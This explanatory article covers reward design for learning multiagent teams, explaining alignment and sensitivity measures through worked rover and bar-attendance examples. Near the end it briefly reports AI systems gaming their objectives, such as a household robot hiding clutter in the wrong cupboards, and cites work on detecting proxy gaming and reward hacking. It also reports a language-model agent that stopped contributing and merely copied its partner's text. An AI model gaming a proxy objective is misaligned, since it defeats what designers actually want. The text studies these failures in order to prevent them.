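# Diagnosing hidden coordination failures in learning multiagent systems by visualising reward structures

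## How a team can fail while every agent's reward looks good

In a multiagent system, several agents (robots, satellites, pieces of software) act in the same environment, and what one achieves depends partly on what the others do. When the agents learn from experience, their designer has to decide what to reward each of them for. If the designer chooses badly, the team can perform poorly while every agent collects as much reward as it can. In 2005 Adrian Agogino and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed a way to catch such failures early. They computed two properties of an agent's reward in many different situations. Alignment is how often the reward moves in the same direction as the team's success, and sensitivity is how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own actions. They then drew the results as a map that a designer can read before training the team.

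### Agents, policies and rewards

The agents in this work learn by reinforcement, which means that each one takes actions, receives a numerical reward from time to time, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. For a simulated rover, the policy may be a small neural network that turns sensor readings into movements; for a simpler agent, it may be a lookup table. Learning changes the policy but not the reward function, so further training does not correct a mistake in the reward function.

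Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, explain why a large system needs many such learners. A single learner controlling everything would have far too many possible policies to search, so the designer gives each agent control of a small part. The designer then has to turn one goal for the whole system into a separate goal for each agent. Wolpert and Tumer distinguish the "world utility" (the team objective, G), which rates the system as a whole, from the "private utility" (the agent reward), which each agent learns to increase. In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert write that the agents work to improve their private utilities, while the designer cares only about the value of G.

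### Three rewards for the same team

Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, write z for the joint state, a full description of the system with all its agents. It has two parts: zᵢ, which depends on agent i, and z₋ᵢ, which covers everything else. The team objective G(z) turns a joint state into a single score. An agent's reward is also a function of the whole of z, because what the others do may change what agent i receives. Agogino and Tumer compare three candidates:

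- shared reward: Tᵢ = G(z)
- local reward: Pᵢ = G(zᵢ)
- difference reward: Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Under T, every agent receives the team's score. P is the score the team would get if agent i were the only agent, so other agents' actions cannot change it. D is the team's actual score minus the score in the same situation without agent i's contribution, so it measures what agent i added. Tumer and Wolpert describe a more general version of D, in which the designer replaces the agent's action with a fixed action. Choosing a "null" action amounts to removing the agent from the system.

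Calculating D requires G(z₋ᵢ), which takes a good deal of knowledge about the rest of the team. Agogino and Tumer warn that this can make D impractical. T often takes less computation, since G can be computed once and used for every agent.

### Two rovers and two sites

Suppose two rovers each choose one of two sites to study. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 6. The team objective counts each visited site once, because more readings from the same site add nothing. There are four possible outcomes.

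| Sites (rover 1, rover 2) | G | T, each rover | P, rover 1 and rover 2 | D, rover 1 and rover 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| A, B | 16 | 16 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| B, A | 16 | 16 | 6 and 10 | 6 and 10 |
| B, B | 6 | 6 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

A rover's difference reward, D, equals the value of its site if it is alone there and 0 if it shares the site. When both rovers are at A, the team scores 10 and would still score 10 if either rover were removed, so each has a D of 10 − 10 = 0. When rover 1 is at A and rover 2 is at B, removing rover 1 would cut the score from 16 to 6, so rover 1 has a D of 16 − 6 = 10.

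When the rovers learn from P, each receives a reward of 10 at A and 6 at B, whatever the other does, so both learn to go to A. Each then receives 10, the highest reward P can give, but the team earns only 10 out of a possible 16.

The rovers' learning curves look even more misleading than their final rewards. If the rovers begin by picking sites at random, all four outcomes are equally likely, so the average local reward is 8 and the average team score is 12. Once both have settled on A, each rover's reward has risen to 10, but the team's score has fallen to 10, which is worse than it averaged by choosing at random.

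Someone who watches only the agents' rewards cannot notice this. P has no term for duplication, so a rover gets the same reward whether or not it shares its site. The best outcomes even look worse, because the two rewards average 8 in (A, B) and 10 in (A, A). Recording G as well would help, but a score of 10 is alarming only to someone who knows that 16 was possible. With two rovers, one can list the outcomes by hand. Agogino and Tumer simulated thirty, which would have more than a billion combinations even if each rover had only two sites to choose from. A hidden coordination failure is a shortfall of this sort, which arises from how the agents' behaviour combines and does not show in their own rewards.

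A related problem arises when designers use language models to write reward functions. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, observe that the models usually revise a reward using summary statistics from training, such as task return and the size of each reward component. These statistics can show that a team is doing badly, but not which rewarded action conflicts with the task or which agent gets the credit for a joint result.

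### Three causes of failure

**Misaligned rewards.** The two rovers fail under P because it rewards a move that hurts the team. If rover 2 leaves B to join rover 1 at A, its own reward rises by 4 while the team loses 6. Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, give a simpler example. If each rover is rewarded for the number of photographs it takes of interesting rocks, hundreds of pictures of one rock earn as much as hundreds of pictures of different rocks.

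Economists call this pattern the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each pursue their own advantage deplete a resource they all need. Current learning systems readily show it too. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes agents in a commons game that learned directly from the game's reward using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They consistently ended up over-harvesting across a range of training settings, and longer training did not fix this. Another family of algorithms behaved differently in the long run on the same game, so the reward alone doesn't explain the over-harvesting.

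Urgun and Gungor found a subtler case in Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use to test cooperation. In one of its kitchens, a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. The game's built-in bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot goes only to the chef who puts it there. The chefs did not learn to cooperate under this scheme, but they did when Urgun and Gungor split the same bonuses equally between them. Urgun and Gungor class this as a misaligned incentive, though for the chef supplying the ingredients, it is just as much a problem that its reward barely reflects its work until somebody delivers a soup.

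**Insensitive rewards.** The shared reward T is the team objective, so raising it always helps the team, but an agent may be unable to detect its own influence on it. Even with two rovers, one that never leaves A will see T rise from 10 to 16 when the other moves to B. Yliniemi and colleagues note that in a team of 100 whose members contribute equally and independently, each agent accounts for about 1 percent of the reward it receives. An agent that happened to do nothing while the others improved would see its reward rise and learn to keep doing nothing. Here too, every agent's reward can climb while some of the team is idle. Tumer and Wolpert compare the effect to stock options, which tie an employee's pay to the company's fortunes but motivate better in a small firm than in a large one, where hardly anyone can see the effect of their own work on the share price.

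Choosing between a noisy shared reward and a selfish local one is still a problem. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, ran the same learning algorithm with each kind of reward in a foraging game. Teams with a shared reward learned to cooperate in both scenarios tested, but the noise in the learning signal grows with the number of agents. Teams with local rewards, especially larger ones, could learn faster but risked settling on behaviour that was poor for the team as a whole.

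Something like the idle rover has also appeared among language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent plans and the other reasons, with a single reward for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, they hid one of its steps from the model and recorded how much the prediction of the next step changed. Both agents had influence before training. Afterwards the reasoning agent's influence had dropped markedly, and it often just copied or summarised the planner's text. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this loss of influence partly to a term in the training formula that favours conversations with fewer turns. Removing that term reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so the experiment does not show that the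 shared reward alone was responsible.

There is also good evidence that a shared reward can work. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents on one collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. Over 200 training steps, their average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. All the agents shared one set of model weights, so each update drew on the whole organisation's experience, and nine agents is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that concern Yliniemi and colleagues. An insensitive reward makes learning harder, but how much harder depends on the size of the team and how much data the designer can collect.

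The difference reward removes both of the faults above, but the two rovers can still fail to coordinate. If the other rover is at A, a rover earns 6 at B and 0 at A, so it should go to B. If the other is at B, it should go to A. Each choice is best for the team given where the other rover is. But (A, B) and (B, A) are equally good, and the reward doesn't determine which rover should take which site. If both rovers start at A and switch at the same time, they meet again at B. If they keep switching together, the team alternates between earning 10 and 6 and never earns 16.

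Real learners usually break such ties by luck. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tested pairs of agents on a game that paid both of them 10 if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. Agents that ignored each other still coordinated quickly, and they reached each of the two solutions in about half of the trials. In other games, learners that shared a single reward could settle into an equilibrium that was worse than another one available to them. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its choice alone. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, point out more generally that policies can each be optimal for the individual agent and still produce poor behaviour by the group. Better alignment doesn't help when the agents already share the team objective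 as their reward. Their rewards level off, and each agent does the best it can given what the others do, just as in a successful team.

### The case for diagnosis before deployment

Yliniemi and colleagues argue for early diagnosis with space exploration in mind. Their article opens with an operator who steers a Mars rover by joystick, sees the terrain change, and orders a turn six minutes too late. The delay is a reason to give rovers autonomy and to get their rewards right beforehand. Limited bandwidth, limited power and the wait for a line of sight make it hard to intervene from outside if a team starts to fail.

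Their other reason is that nobody may notice the problem. A rover that carefully observes a point of interest appears to be doing its job, even when its teammates have already gathered all the useful information there. Exploring another planet is hard, so a disappointing result has many possible explanations other than poor coordination, and the engineers may not know what the team could have achieved. This reason also applies to teams on Earth. A warehouse operator can walk over and stop a robot, but will do so only after noticing that something is wrong.

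Yliniemi and colleagues accept that simulating the whole mission in advance gives good bounds on performance in the scenarios that engineers can anticipate. But rovers that learn will also meet situations outside those scenarios, and their rewards have to be aligned and sensitive there too. This is a reason to examine the reward function directly. The method that Agogino and Tumer proposed in 2005 depends only on the problem and the rewards, so a designer can compare candidate rewards before choosing a learning algorithm.

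## Alignment: does raising an agent's reward raise the team's?

The two rovers failed under the local reward P because a move that raised one rover's reward lowered the team's score. In 1999 Wolpert and Tumer stated a condition that rules out every such move. A reward either meets this condition or doesn't, so in 2005 Agogino and Tumer turned it into the measure of alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that also lets a designer compare rewards that don't fully meet the condition.

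### The all-or-nothing condition

Wolpert and Tumer first considered a weaker requirement. They call a system "weakly trivial" if any change that leaves no agent worse off also leaves the team no worse off. Road traffic is weakly trivial if each driver's reward is a quick journey and the team objective is the sum of those rewards, because a sum cannot fall when none of its parts does. But this property does little to prevent rush-hour congestion, because drivers choose only their own behaviour, and what saves one driver time may delay the others.

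They therefore compared situations that differ only in what one agent does. They call a system "factored" if, for every agent i and every such comparison,

sgn[gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] = sgn[G(z) − G(z′)]

Here gᵢ is agent i's reward, and z and z′ are joint states that differ only in agent i's part. sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The condition holds only if every such change by the agent raises both gᵢ and G, lowers both, or leaves both unchanged.

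Agogino and Tumer's *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems* states the same requirement without signs: gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′). Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) uses percentile ranks. It ranks an agent's move against all the other moves the agent could have made, once by the agent's own reward and once by G. In a factored system, the two ranks are always equal. For a rover whose teammate is at A, going to A ranks highest by P and lowest by G.

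All these versions depend only on order, so the units of the reward don't matter. Wolpert and Tumer also prove that a reward qualifies if and only if it is an increasing function of G for any given behaviour by the other agents. Twice the shared reward qualifies, and so does the shared reward plus a bonus that depends only on what the others do.

In a factored system, every equilibrium is a local maximum of the team's score, G, meaning that no agent could raise G by changing its behaviour alone. But an agent can still lower a teammate's reward while raising G. In Agogino and Tumer's rover simulations, only the closest observation of each point of interest counts towards G, so a rover that moves in closer than a teammate raises G and takes the credit for that point away from the teammate.

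### From a condition to a score

Many useful rewards don't meet this condition. Wolpert and Tumer give an example in which each of two agents has a number and G is the product of the numbers. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on its own number and rises with it. Raising that number then raises G if the other agent's number is positive and lowers G if it is negative. They call the system "anti-factored" in the second case. For rewards that fail the condition, a designer needs to know how often, and where, actions that raise the agent's reward lower G.

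Agogino and Tumer define the "degree of factoredness" of a reward gᵢ at a joint state z as

F(gᵢ, z) = Σ u[(gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)) × (G(z) − G(z′))] ÷ Σ 1

Both sums run over joint states z′ that differ from z only in agent i's part. The first bracket is the difference in the agent's reward between the two states, and the second is the difference in the team objective. Their product is positive only if both differences have the same sign. The unit step function u turns a positive product into 1 and a zero or negative product into 0. The numerator adds up these values, and the denominator, Σ 1, counts all the comparisons. The ratio is therefore the share of changes to agent i's part that move its reward and the team objective in the same direction.

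In the two-rover example, each rover has only one alternative, so each score is based on one comparison. The table shows how each quantity changes when rover 1 moves from B to A.

| Rover 2's site | Change in G | Change in T | Change in D | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −6 | −6 | +4 |
| B | +10 | +10 | +10 | +4 |

When rover 2 is at A, the product for P is 4 × (−6) = −24, so P scores 0. When rover 2 is at B, the product is 4 × 10 = 40 and P scores 1. T and D score 1 in both rows.

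Averaged over the four outcomes, P scores 0.5, no better than chance. That average is misleading, because P is right every time the other rover is at B and wrong every time it is at A. All the errors concern duplicate visits to A, which is where both rovers end up when they learn from P. Wolpert and Tumer advise designers to put more weight on alignment as a system gets closer to an equilibrium, so that it doesn't settle in the wrong place. An overall average cannot show whether the errors lie near the equilibrium. Agogino and Tumer therefore calculate the score separately for each joint state and look at how it varies. When there are too many alternatives to list, they estimate the score from a sample.

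In *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) accept that the team's final performance is the best evidence that a reward works. But they argue that in continuous, noisy problems it is hard to tell whether a good result comes from the reward or from the learning algorithm. The alignment score, by contrast, does not depend on the learning algorithm.

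It matters that z and z′ differ only in agent i's part. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula with sums over all z and all z′ and does not state this restriction. Without it, the two-rover example has six pairs of different outcomes to compare. Rover 1's difference reward D agrees with G on only four of them and the shared reward on five, so neither counts as fully aligned. One pair on which D fails to agree with G is (A, A) and (B, B). G falls from 10 in the first to 6 in the second, while rover 1 adds nothing to the team in either. Neither rover can make that change alone, so the comparison is irrelevant to whether D gives rover 1 a good incentive.

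### Why the difference reward is aligned

In the table, D changes by exactly as much as G, and this follows from how D is defined. For two joint states that differ only in agent i's part,

Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = [G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z′) − G(z′₋ᵢ)]

The part of the state that does not depend on agent i is the same in both, so z₋ᵢ = z′₋ᵢ and the two subtracted terms cancel. That leaves

Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′)

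The product inside the step function is then the square of the change in G, which is positive whenever G changes at all.

The proof requires only that agent i cannot alter G(z₋ᵢ), whatever its value. As Wolpert and Tumer point out, a designer can therefore subtract any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own move without losing alignment. In one of their examples, four players each choose among three moves. When calculating the subtracted term, Wolpert and Tumer replace one player's move with either a "null" move or an average, an otherwise illegal move that takes a third of each option. Both resulting rewards are fully aligned, but they remove different amounts of noise from the other players, which affects sensitivity.

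The proof fails if the subtracted term changes with the agent's behaviour, which can easily happen when agents react to one another. Suppose rover 2 always follows rover 1 to the same site. The team earns 10 if rover 1 picks A and 6 if it picks B, so rover 1 should pick A. If a designer calculates D by removing only rover 1, rover 2 is still at the chosen site and earns the same 10 or 6 alone. D is then 0 at both sites, and its alignment score is also 0.

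Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by working with an agent's "effect set", everything that a change in the agent's behaviour would alter, including the later behaviour of others. They prove that D is factored if the designer fixes the whole effect set at constant values. In the follower example, that means removing rover 2 along with rover 1. The subtracted term is then constant, so D again rises and falls with G. The designer needs to know that rover 2 follows, but not what it would have done without a leader.

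### Size, ties and joint moves

The step function records only whether two changes have the same sign, not how large they are. Suppose a rover has ten alternatives to its present position. Nine would raise both its reward and the team's score, G, by 1. The tenth would raise its reward by 2 but lower G by 100. The reward's alignment score is 0.9, yet a rover that learns to maximise its reward will choose the tenth. A high alignment score is therefore reassuring only if the remaining disagreements do little harm to G or the agent has no reason to seek them out. A designer can check this by recording how much G falls in each comparison where it disagrees with the reward.

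If a change by agent i leaves G as it was, the product in the formula is zero and the step function counts the tie as a failure. This applies to every reward, including T. A system in which every agent's reward equals G therefore has a degree of factoredness of 1 only if every single-agent change alters G. Agogino and Tumer omit this condition when they give such a system as a "trivial example" of a degree of 1.

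Suppose site B is worthless and rover 2 is at A. The team then earns 10 whatever rover 1 does. T stays at 10 and D stays at 0, while P still gives rover 1 a reward of 10 for going to A and nothing for going to B. The formula gives all three rewards a score of 0, but only T and D meet the 1999 condition, because they don't change when G doesn't. P fails because it rewards rover 1 for a choice that makes no difference to the team.

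Such ties are also common in the rover simulations. A rover that is not the closest to any point of interest, before or after it moves, leaves G unchanged. Tasks that give no reward until several agents cooperate have even larger areas where G is flat. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the reward moves against G or that the agent's choice does not affect G. A score below 0.5 is not enough to show that a reward is antialigned, meaning that it moves against G more often than with it.

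A designer can count a tie as an agreement when neither quantity changes, which follows the 1999 condition and returns T and D to the maximum score. Leaving out every comparison in which G is flat also does this, but it hides faults like P's preference for A in this example. Reporting agreements, disagreements and ties separately is the most informative choice.

**Joint moves.** The score covers changes by one agent at a time, which limits what even perfect alignment can guarantee. A proof in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit explicit. In their method, each agent has its own evaluator, a person or an automated rule, which compares samples of behaviour and picks the one it prefers. The proof assumes that an evaluator prefers an agent's new policy exactly when that policy would raise the team's expected long-run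 reward while the other agents keep theirs. This assumption is the factored condition applied to whole policies.

The agents then take turns to adopt any policy that their evaluator prefers. Each switch raises the team's expected reward, so the team never returns to an earlier combination of policies. The number of combinations is finite, so the process must stop, and it stops only when no agent can raise that reward alone. The theorem proves only that the team reaches an equilibrium, although Mu and colleagues describe their assumption as driving the team towards globally optimal policies. They acknowledge that the procedure is impractical, since it needs samples of unlimited length and a judgement on every possible change of policy.

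An equilibrium can be far from the best result. Suppose the rovers have a third site, C, worth 30 if both study it and nothing otherwise. With one rover at A and the other at B, the team earns 16. A rover that leaves for C alone cuts this to 6 or 10, so a perfectly aligned reward correctly discourages the move, and the team never earns 30.

### Comparing actions instead of states

Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Complex Domains*, adapted the measure for use while a team is operating. Their rovers had several simple policies, such as one for approaching points of interest and one for approaching other rovers, each trained on its own reward. At every step a rover had to decide which policy to follow, and it chose the one whose reward was most closely aligned with the team objective from where it stood. For this they defined alignment over a set of states S₀ as

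A(S₀) = Σₛ Σₐ Σₐ′ u[(R_loc(s, a) − R_loc(s, a′)) × (R_glo(s, a) − R_glo(s, a′))] ÷ Σₛ Σₐ Σₐ′ 1

Here s is a state in S₀, and a and a′ are actions the agent could take in s. R_loc is the simple reward and R_glo is the team objective. When there are too many possible actions to list, as when a rover can move any distance in any direction, Klinkhammer and colleagues suggest sampling them.

The biggest change is that the 2018 formula covers only what the rover can do next, whereas z′ in the 2005 formula can put the rover anywhere on the map, including places many steps away. This suits a rover choosing its next move, but it also makes ties more likely, because a single step often has no effect on G even when a longer journey would. Klinkhammer and colleagues ran into this problem when mapping which of two rewards was better aligned at each position. Where G had no local gradient, they called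 both rewards "ambiguously aligned" and left the map blank.

The 2018 formula also compares every action with every other, whereas the 2005 version compares the agent's actual situation with each alternative. The 2018 formula includes the pairs in which a and a′ are the same action. Nothing changes in those pairs, so they add to the denominator but never to the numerator. With n actions, they make up n of the n² pairs, so the highest possible score is 1 − 1/n. For a rover choosing between A and B, even the shared reward T gets 0.5. P gets 0 when the other rover is at A and 0.5 when it is at B.

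With 100 actions, the ceiling is 0.99 and hardly matters. It also doesn't affect the choice between rewards in the same state, because it is the same for every reward. But scores for states with few available actions and states with many will differ for reasons unrelated to the rewards, unless the identical pairs are removed first.

### Alignment with the wrong objective

All these formulas take G as given. Wolpert and Tumer consistently call it the "provided" world utility and ask how to get a group of learners to achieve a high value of it. An alignment score does not measure whether a high value of G is what the designers want.

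Suppose the scientists behind the two-rover mission would value a second reading at A at 8, because it would let them check the first. Two rovers at A are then worth 18 to them, more than the 16 for visiting both sites. But the engineers wrote a G that counts each site once. The scores depend on G, which has not changed, so D still scores 1 everywhere and P still scores 0 when the other rover is at A. Yet D discourages the rovers from sharing a site, while P sends both to A, as the scientists wanted. Both scores correctly measure agreement with G, but G is the wrong objective.

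Mistakes of this kind are common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assumes that designers can rarely write a reward by hand that fully captures what they want, so they usually settle for a simpler proxy. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, many of which met the stated objective in a way that the designers had not intended. The paper illustrates the risk with a household robot that learns to minimise visible clutter and may do so by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. If a team of such robots shared that objective as its reward, any robot that hid a mug would raise both its own reward and G.

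The same gap can arise when an algorithm learns its own estimate of how well the team will do. QMIX, a widely used training method, combines a value estimate for each agent into an estimate for the whole team. Kim and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing full factoredness, but the guarantee ties the agents' values only to the team estimate. If that estimate is wrong, agents can be perfectly aligned with it and still make choices that lower the real G.

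Testing G itself requires comparing it with what people want. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) credits Skalse and colleagues with the first formal definition of an "unhackable" proxy, one for which raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This definition closely resembles the factored condition. For a team, G is the proxy and the designers' real aims are the true reward. The definition is hard to apply because nobody has written those aims down as a function. If the designers had such a function, they would have used it as G.

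A more practical test is to ask people to rank examples. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how a person and a reward function rank the same patterns of behaviour. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties, and it can work from a partial ranking. For the two rovers, one question would have been enough to show that G doesn't match the scientists' preferences. If the scientists had been asked to choose between two readings from A and one from each site, they would have chosen the outcome that G ranks lower.

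## Sensitivity: can an agent detect its own effect on its reward?

The shared reward T is fully aligned, but teammates' choices also affect it, so an agent may learn little from it. Agogino and Tumer's second measure, sensitivity, which they call "learnability", compares how much an agent's own behaviour changes its reward with how much everyone else's behaviour does.

### Comparing two changes

Agogino and Tumer take a joint state z and an alternative z′, and mix them in two ways. First they replace only agent i's part of z with its part of z′. Then they keep agent i's part and replace everyone else's. The "point learnability" of a reward gᵢ is the ratio of the two resulting changes:

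L(gᵢ, z, z′) = |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′ᵢ, z₋ᵢ)| ÷ |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ)|

This is a signal-to-noise ratio. The numerator is the signal, the change in agent i's reward that agent i causes, and the denominator is the noise, the change that the other agents cause while agent i acts as before. When the ratio is below 1, the other agents affect agent i's reward more than agent i does. The sensitivity of the reward at z is the average of this ratio over many alternatives z′.

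Replacing everyone else never changes the local reward P, so the bottom of the ratio is zero and P scores infinity.

Whether T or the difference reward D scores higher depends on the situation. Suppose both rovers are at A, and the alternative is that both are at B. If either rover moves alone, T rises from 10 to 16, so T scores 6/6 = 1. Rover 1's difference reward rises from 0 to 6 when rover 1 moves, but from 0 to 10 when rover 2 moves, because rover 1 then has the better site to itself. D therefore scores 6/10 = 0.6, which is worse than T. The table gives rover 1's scores from all four starting points, when the alternative is for both rovers to switch sites.

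| Starting sites (rover 1, rover 2) | T | D |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 6/6 = 1 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| A, B | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 10/10 = 1 |
| B, A | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| B, B | 10/10 = 1 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |

Both columns average 1.07. In a team of two, D has no overall advantage here.

### Why team size matters

A third rover now joins the team, working alone and choosing between a site worth 30 and one worth 4. The first two rovers are at A, the third is at the site worth 30, and the team earns 40. In the alternative, the first two are at B and the third is at the site worth 4.

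Rover 1's own move still adds 6 to T. When the other two change instead, rover 2's change adds 6 and rover 3's subtracts 26, so T falls from 40 to 20. The sensitivity of T is now 6/20 = 0.3. D stays at 0.6 because rover 3's site adds the same amount to the team's score with or without rover 1, so the subtraction cancels it. If all three rovers switch, D has a higher sensitivity than T from all eight possible starting points, with averages of 1.07 for D and 0.34 for T.

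Each further rover of this kind adds noise to T but not to D. If the extra rovers choose independently, the variances of their contributions add, so a hundred of them make T fluctuate about ten times as much as one does. The noise in D comes only from teammates whose choices alter what rover 1 adds, which in this example is only rover 2. D's advantage shrinks when the agents' work is interdependent. In the extreme case, the team scores zero unless every agent succeeds, so its score without agent i is always zero and D equals T.

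### Averages that mislead

A single infinite ratio makes the average in Agogino and Tumer's definition infinite. This happens even for T. One of the alternatives to (A, A) is (B, A), in which rover 2 stays where it is, so the denominator is zero.

A designer can leave such cases out, but a very small denominator distorts the average almost as badly. Suppose the third rover's second site were worth 24.1 instead of 4. When the other two rovers change, rover 2 adds 6 to T and rover 3 subtracts 5.9. T changes by only 0.1, so its score is 6/0.1 = 60, although both teammates strongly influence it. If nine comparisons score 0.3 and a tenth scores 60, the average is about 6.3, which is not close to any of the ten scores.

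Kim and colleagues define sensitivity differently, as the average change caused by the agent divided by the average change caused by the others. For the same ten comparisons, this gives 6/18.01, or about 0.33. They also train a filter on each agent's inputs to increase sensitivity, optimising the ratio's numerator and denominator separately for numerical reasons. They describe sensitivity as hard to calculate in complex environments, and note that several popular training methods aim for alignment without explicitly considering sensitivity.

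Sensitivity is a ratio, so it also doesn't show the size of the signal. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* adds that a better signal-to-noise ratio helps an agent only if the signal itself doesn't shrink. Wolpert and Tumer warned in 1999 that a single value has no significance by itself. They preferred averages over a region, particularly over situations in which the agent isn't yet making its best move, because an agent has nothing left to learn in a situation where it already does.

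### Gaining sensitivity without losing alignment

T is fully aligned but becomes less sensitive as the team grows, while P is infinitely sensitive but often misaligned. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert note in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* that in general no system can have both perfect alignment and infinite sensitivity for all its agents.

The two rovers show why. If rover 1's reward is infinitely sensitive, it doesn't depend on rover 2, so it must rank A and B in the same order wherever rover 2 is. But the better choice for the team is B when rover 2 is at A, and A when rover 2 is at B, so that ranking is wrong in one of the two cases. The third rover doesn't have this conflict. Its local reward is both perfectly aligned and infinitely sensitive, because the site worth 30 is always its better choice.

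In 2001 Wolpert and Tumer looked for the most sensitive reward among those certain to be aligned. They started from rewards of the form G(z) minus some quantity that agent i cannot affect, and asked which quantity removes the most noise. Using "opacity", which is roughly the inverse of sensitivity, they proved that an agent's expected opacity limits how highly its moves can be expected to rank among its options. Low opacity is therefore necessary for good choices but doesn't guarantee them.

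Under approximations that they call "usually benign", the best quantity to subtract is the team score the agent would produce on average, given what the others are doing:

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − E[G | z₋ᵢ]

The expectation averages over agent i's own possible moves. Wolpert and Tumer named the result the aristocrat utility because it measures how much better or worse the agent's actual move is than its average one. Suppose rover 1 picks A and B equally often. With rover 2 at A, the team earns 10 or 16 from the first two sites, an average of 13, so rover 1 receives −3 at A and +3 at B. With rover 2 at B, the average is 11, so rover 1 receives +5 at A and −5 at B.

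Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari (2003), in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, measure sensitivity by dividing the difference in average reward between two of an agent's moves by the typical spread of the reward when the agent repeats a move. This measure suits the comparison here and avoids most of the trouble with small denominators. The next table applies a simplified version to rover 1 in the team of three, with every rover choosing at random.

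| Reward | Average at A minus average at B | Variance while rover 1 stays put | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 186 | 0.15 |
| D | 2 | 17 | 0.49 |
| Aristocrat utility | 2 | 16 | 0.50 |
| P | 4 | 0 | infinite |

The three aligned rewards carry the same signal and differ only in noise. The aristocrat utility has the least noise, and D has only slightly more. P has no noise, but it would lead both rovers to A.

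The aristocrat utility has a practical drawback, which Wolpert and Tumer call a self-consistency problem. Calculating the utility requires the probabilities of the agent's own moves, but those probabilities change once the agent starts learning from this reward. The reward is then no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's new behaviour.

Their workaround for this is the wonderful life utility, the general form of D in which a fixed action replaces the agent's own in the subtracted term. It is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. Any fixed action preserves alignment, so a designer can choose the one that gives the least noise, usually the one closest to the agent's average behaviour.

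### 168 agents and one bar

In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested these ideas on a variant of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Every week, each of 168 agents picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth αx·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, and the team objective was the total over the week. In one setting α was 1 for every night. In the other it was 7 for a single night and 0 for the rest. Only 42 agents were needed to put six in the bar every night, so the agents had to learn which nights to leave overcrowded.

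Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards. The first (T) gave every agent the week's total. The second, the wonderful life reward, was the value of the agent's night minus the value that night would have had with one fewer visitor. The third, "uniform division", split the value of each night equally among the agents who came. Agents used the same simple learning algorithm with all three rewards. Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night, moved it towards the reward it received after each visit, and favoured nights with high estimates, experimenting less over time. The results are averages over 50 runs.

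With the wonderful life reward, the agents converged to the best possible attendance. With the shared reward they reached the same attendance, but it took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, more than 4 times as long, and 6,500 weeks, or 125 years, when all seven nights counted equally, more than 30 times as long. Wolpert and colleagues attribute the delay to the number of agents diluting the signal. Here an insensitive reward slowed learning but did not change the final result. Such a delay is tolerable in a quick simulation but prohibitive for robots that learn on the job.

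Uniform division did much worse. The team's results were poor from the start and deteriorated as the agents learned, because an agent could increase its own reward while reducing the team's. When only one night counts and six agents attend, the team earns 15.45. A seventh agent reduces this to 15.26 but receives a seventh of it, 2.18, instead of nothing on another night. Each additional agent has the same incentive to attend, and if all 168 do, the night is worth less than a billionth of a point.

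Splitting each night's reward equally among the agents who attend sounds fair, and it makes an agent's reward depend only on the night it attends, but it also rewards agents for crowding a bar that is already full. When all seven nights count, agents gain by moving from busier nights to quieter ones, which pushes them towards an even 24 a night. That even spread earns the team about 3.1, whereas six visitors on each of six nights, with everyone else on the seventh, would earn 13.2.

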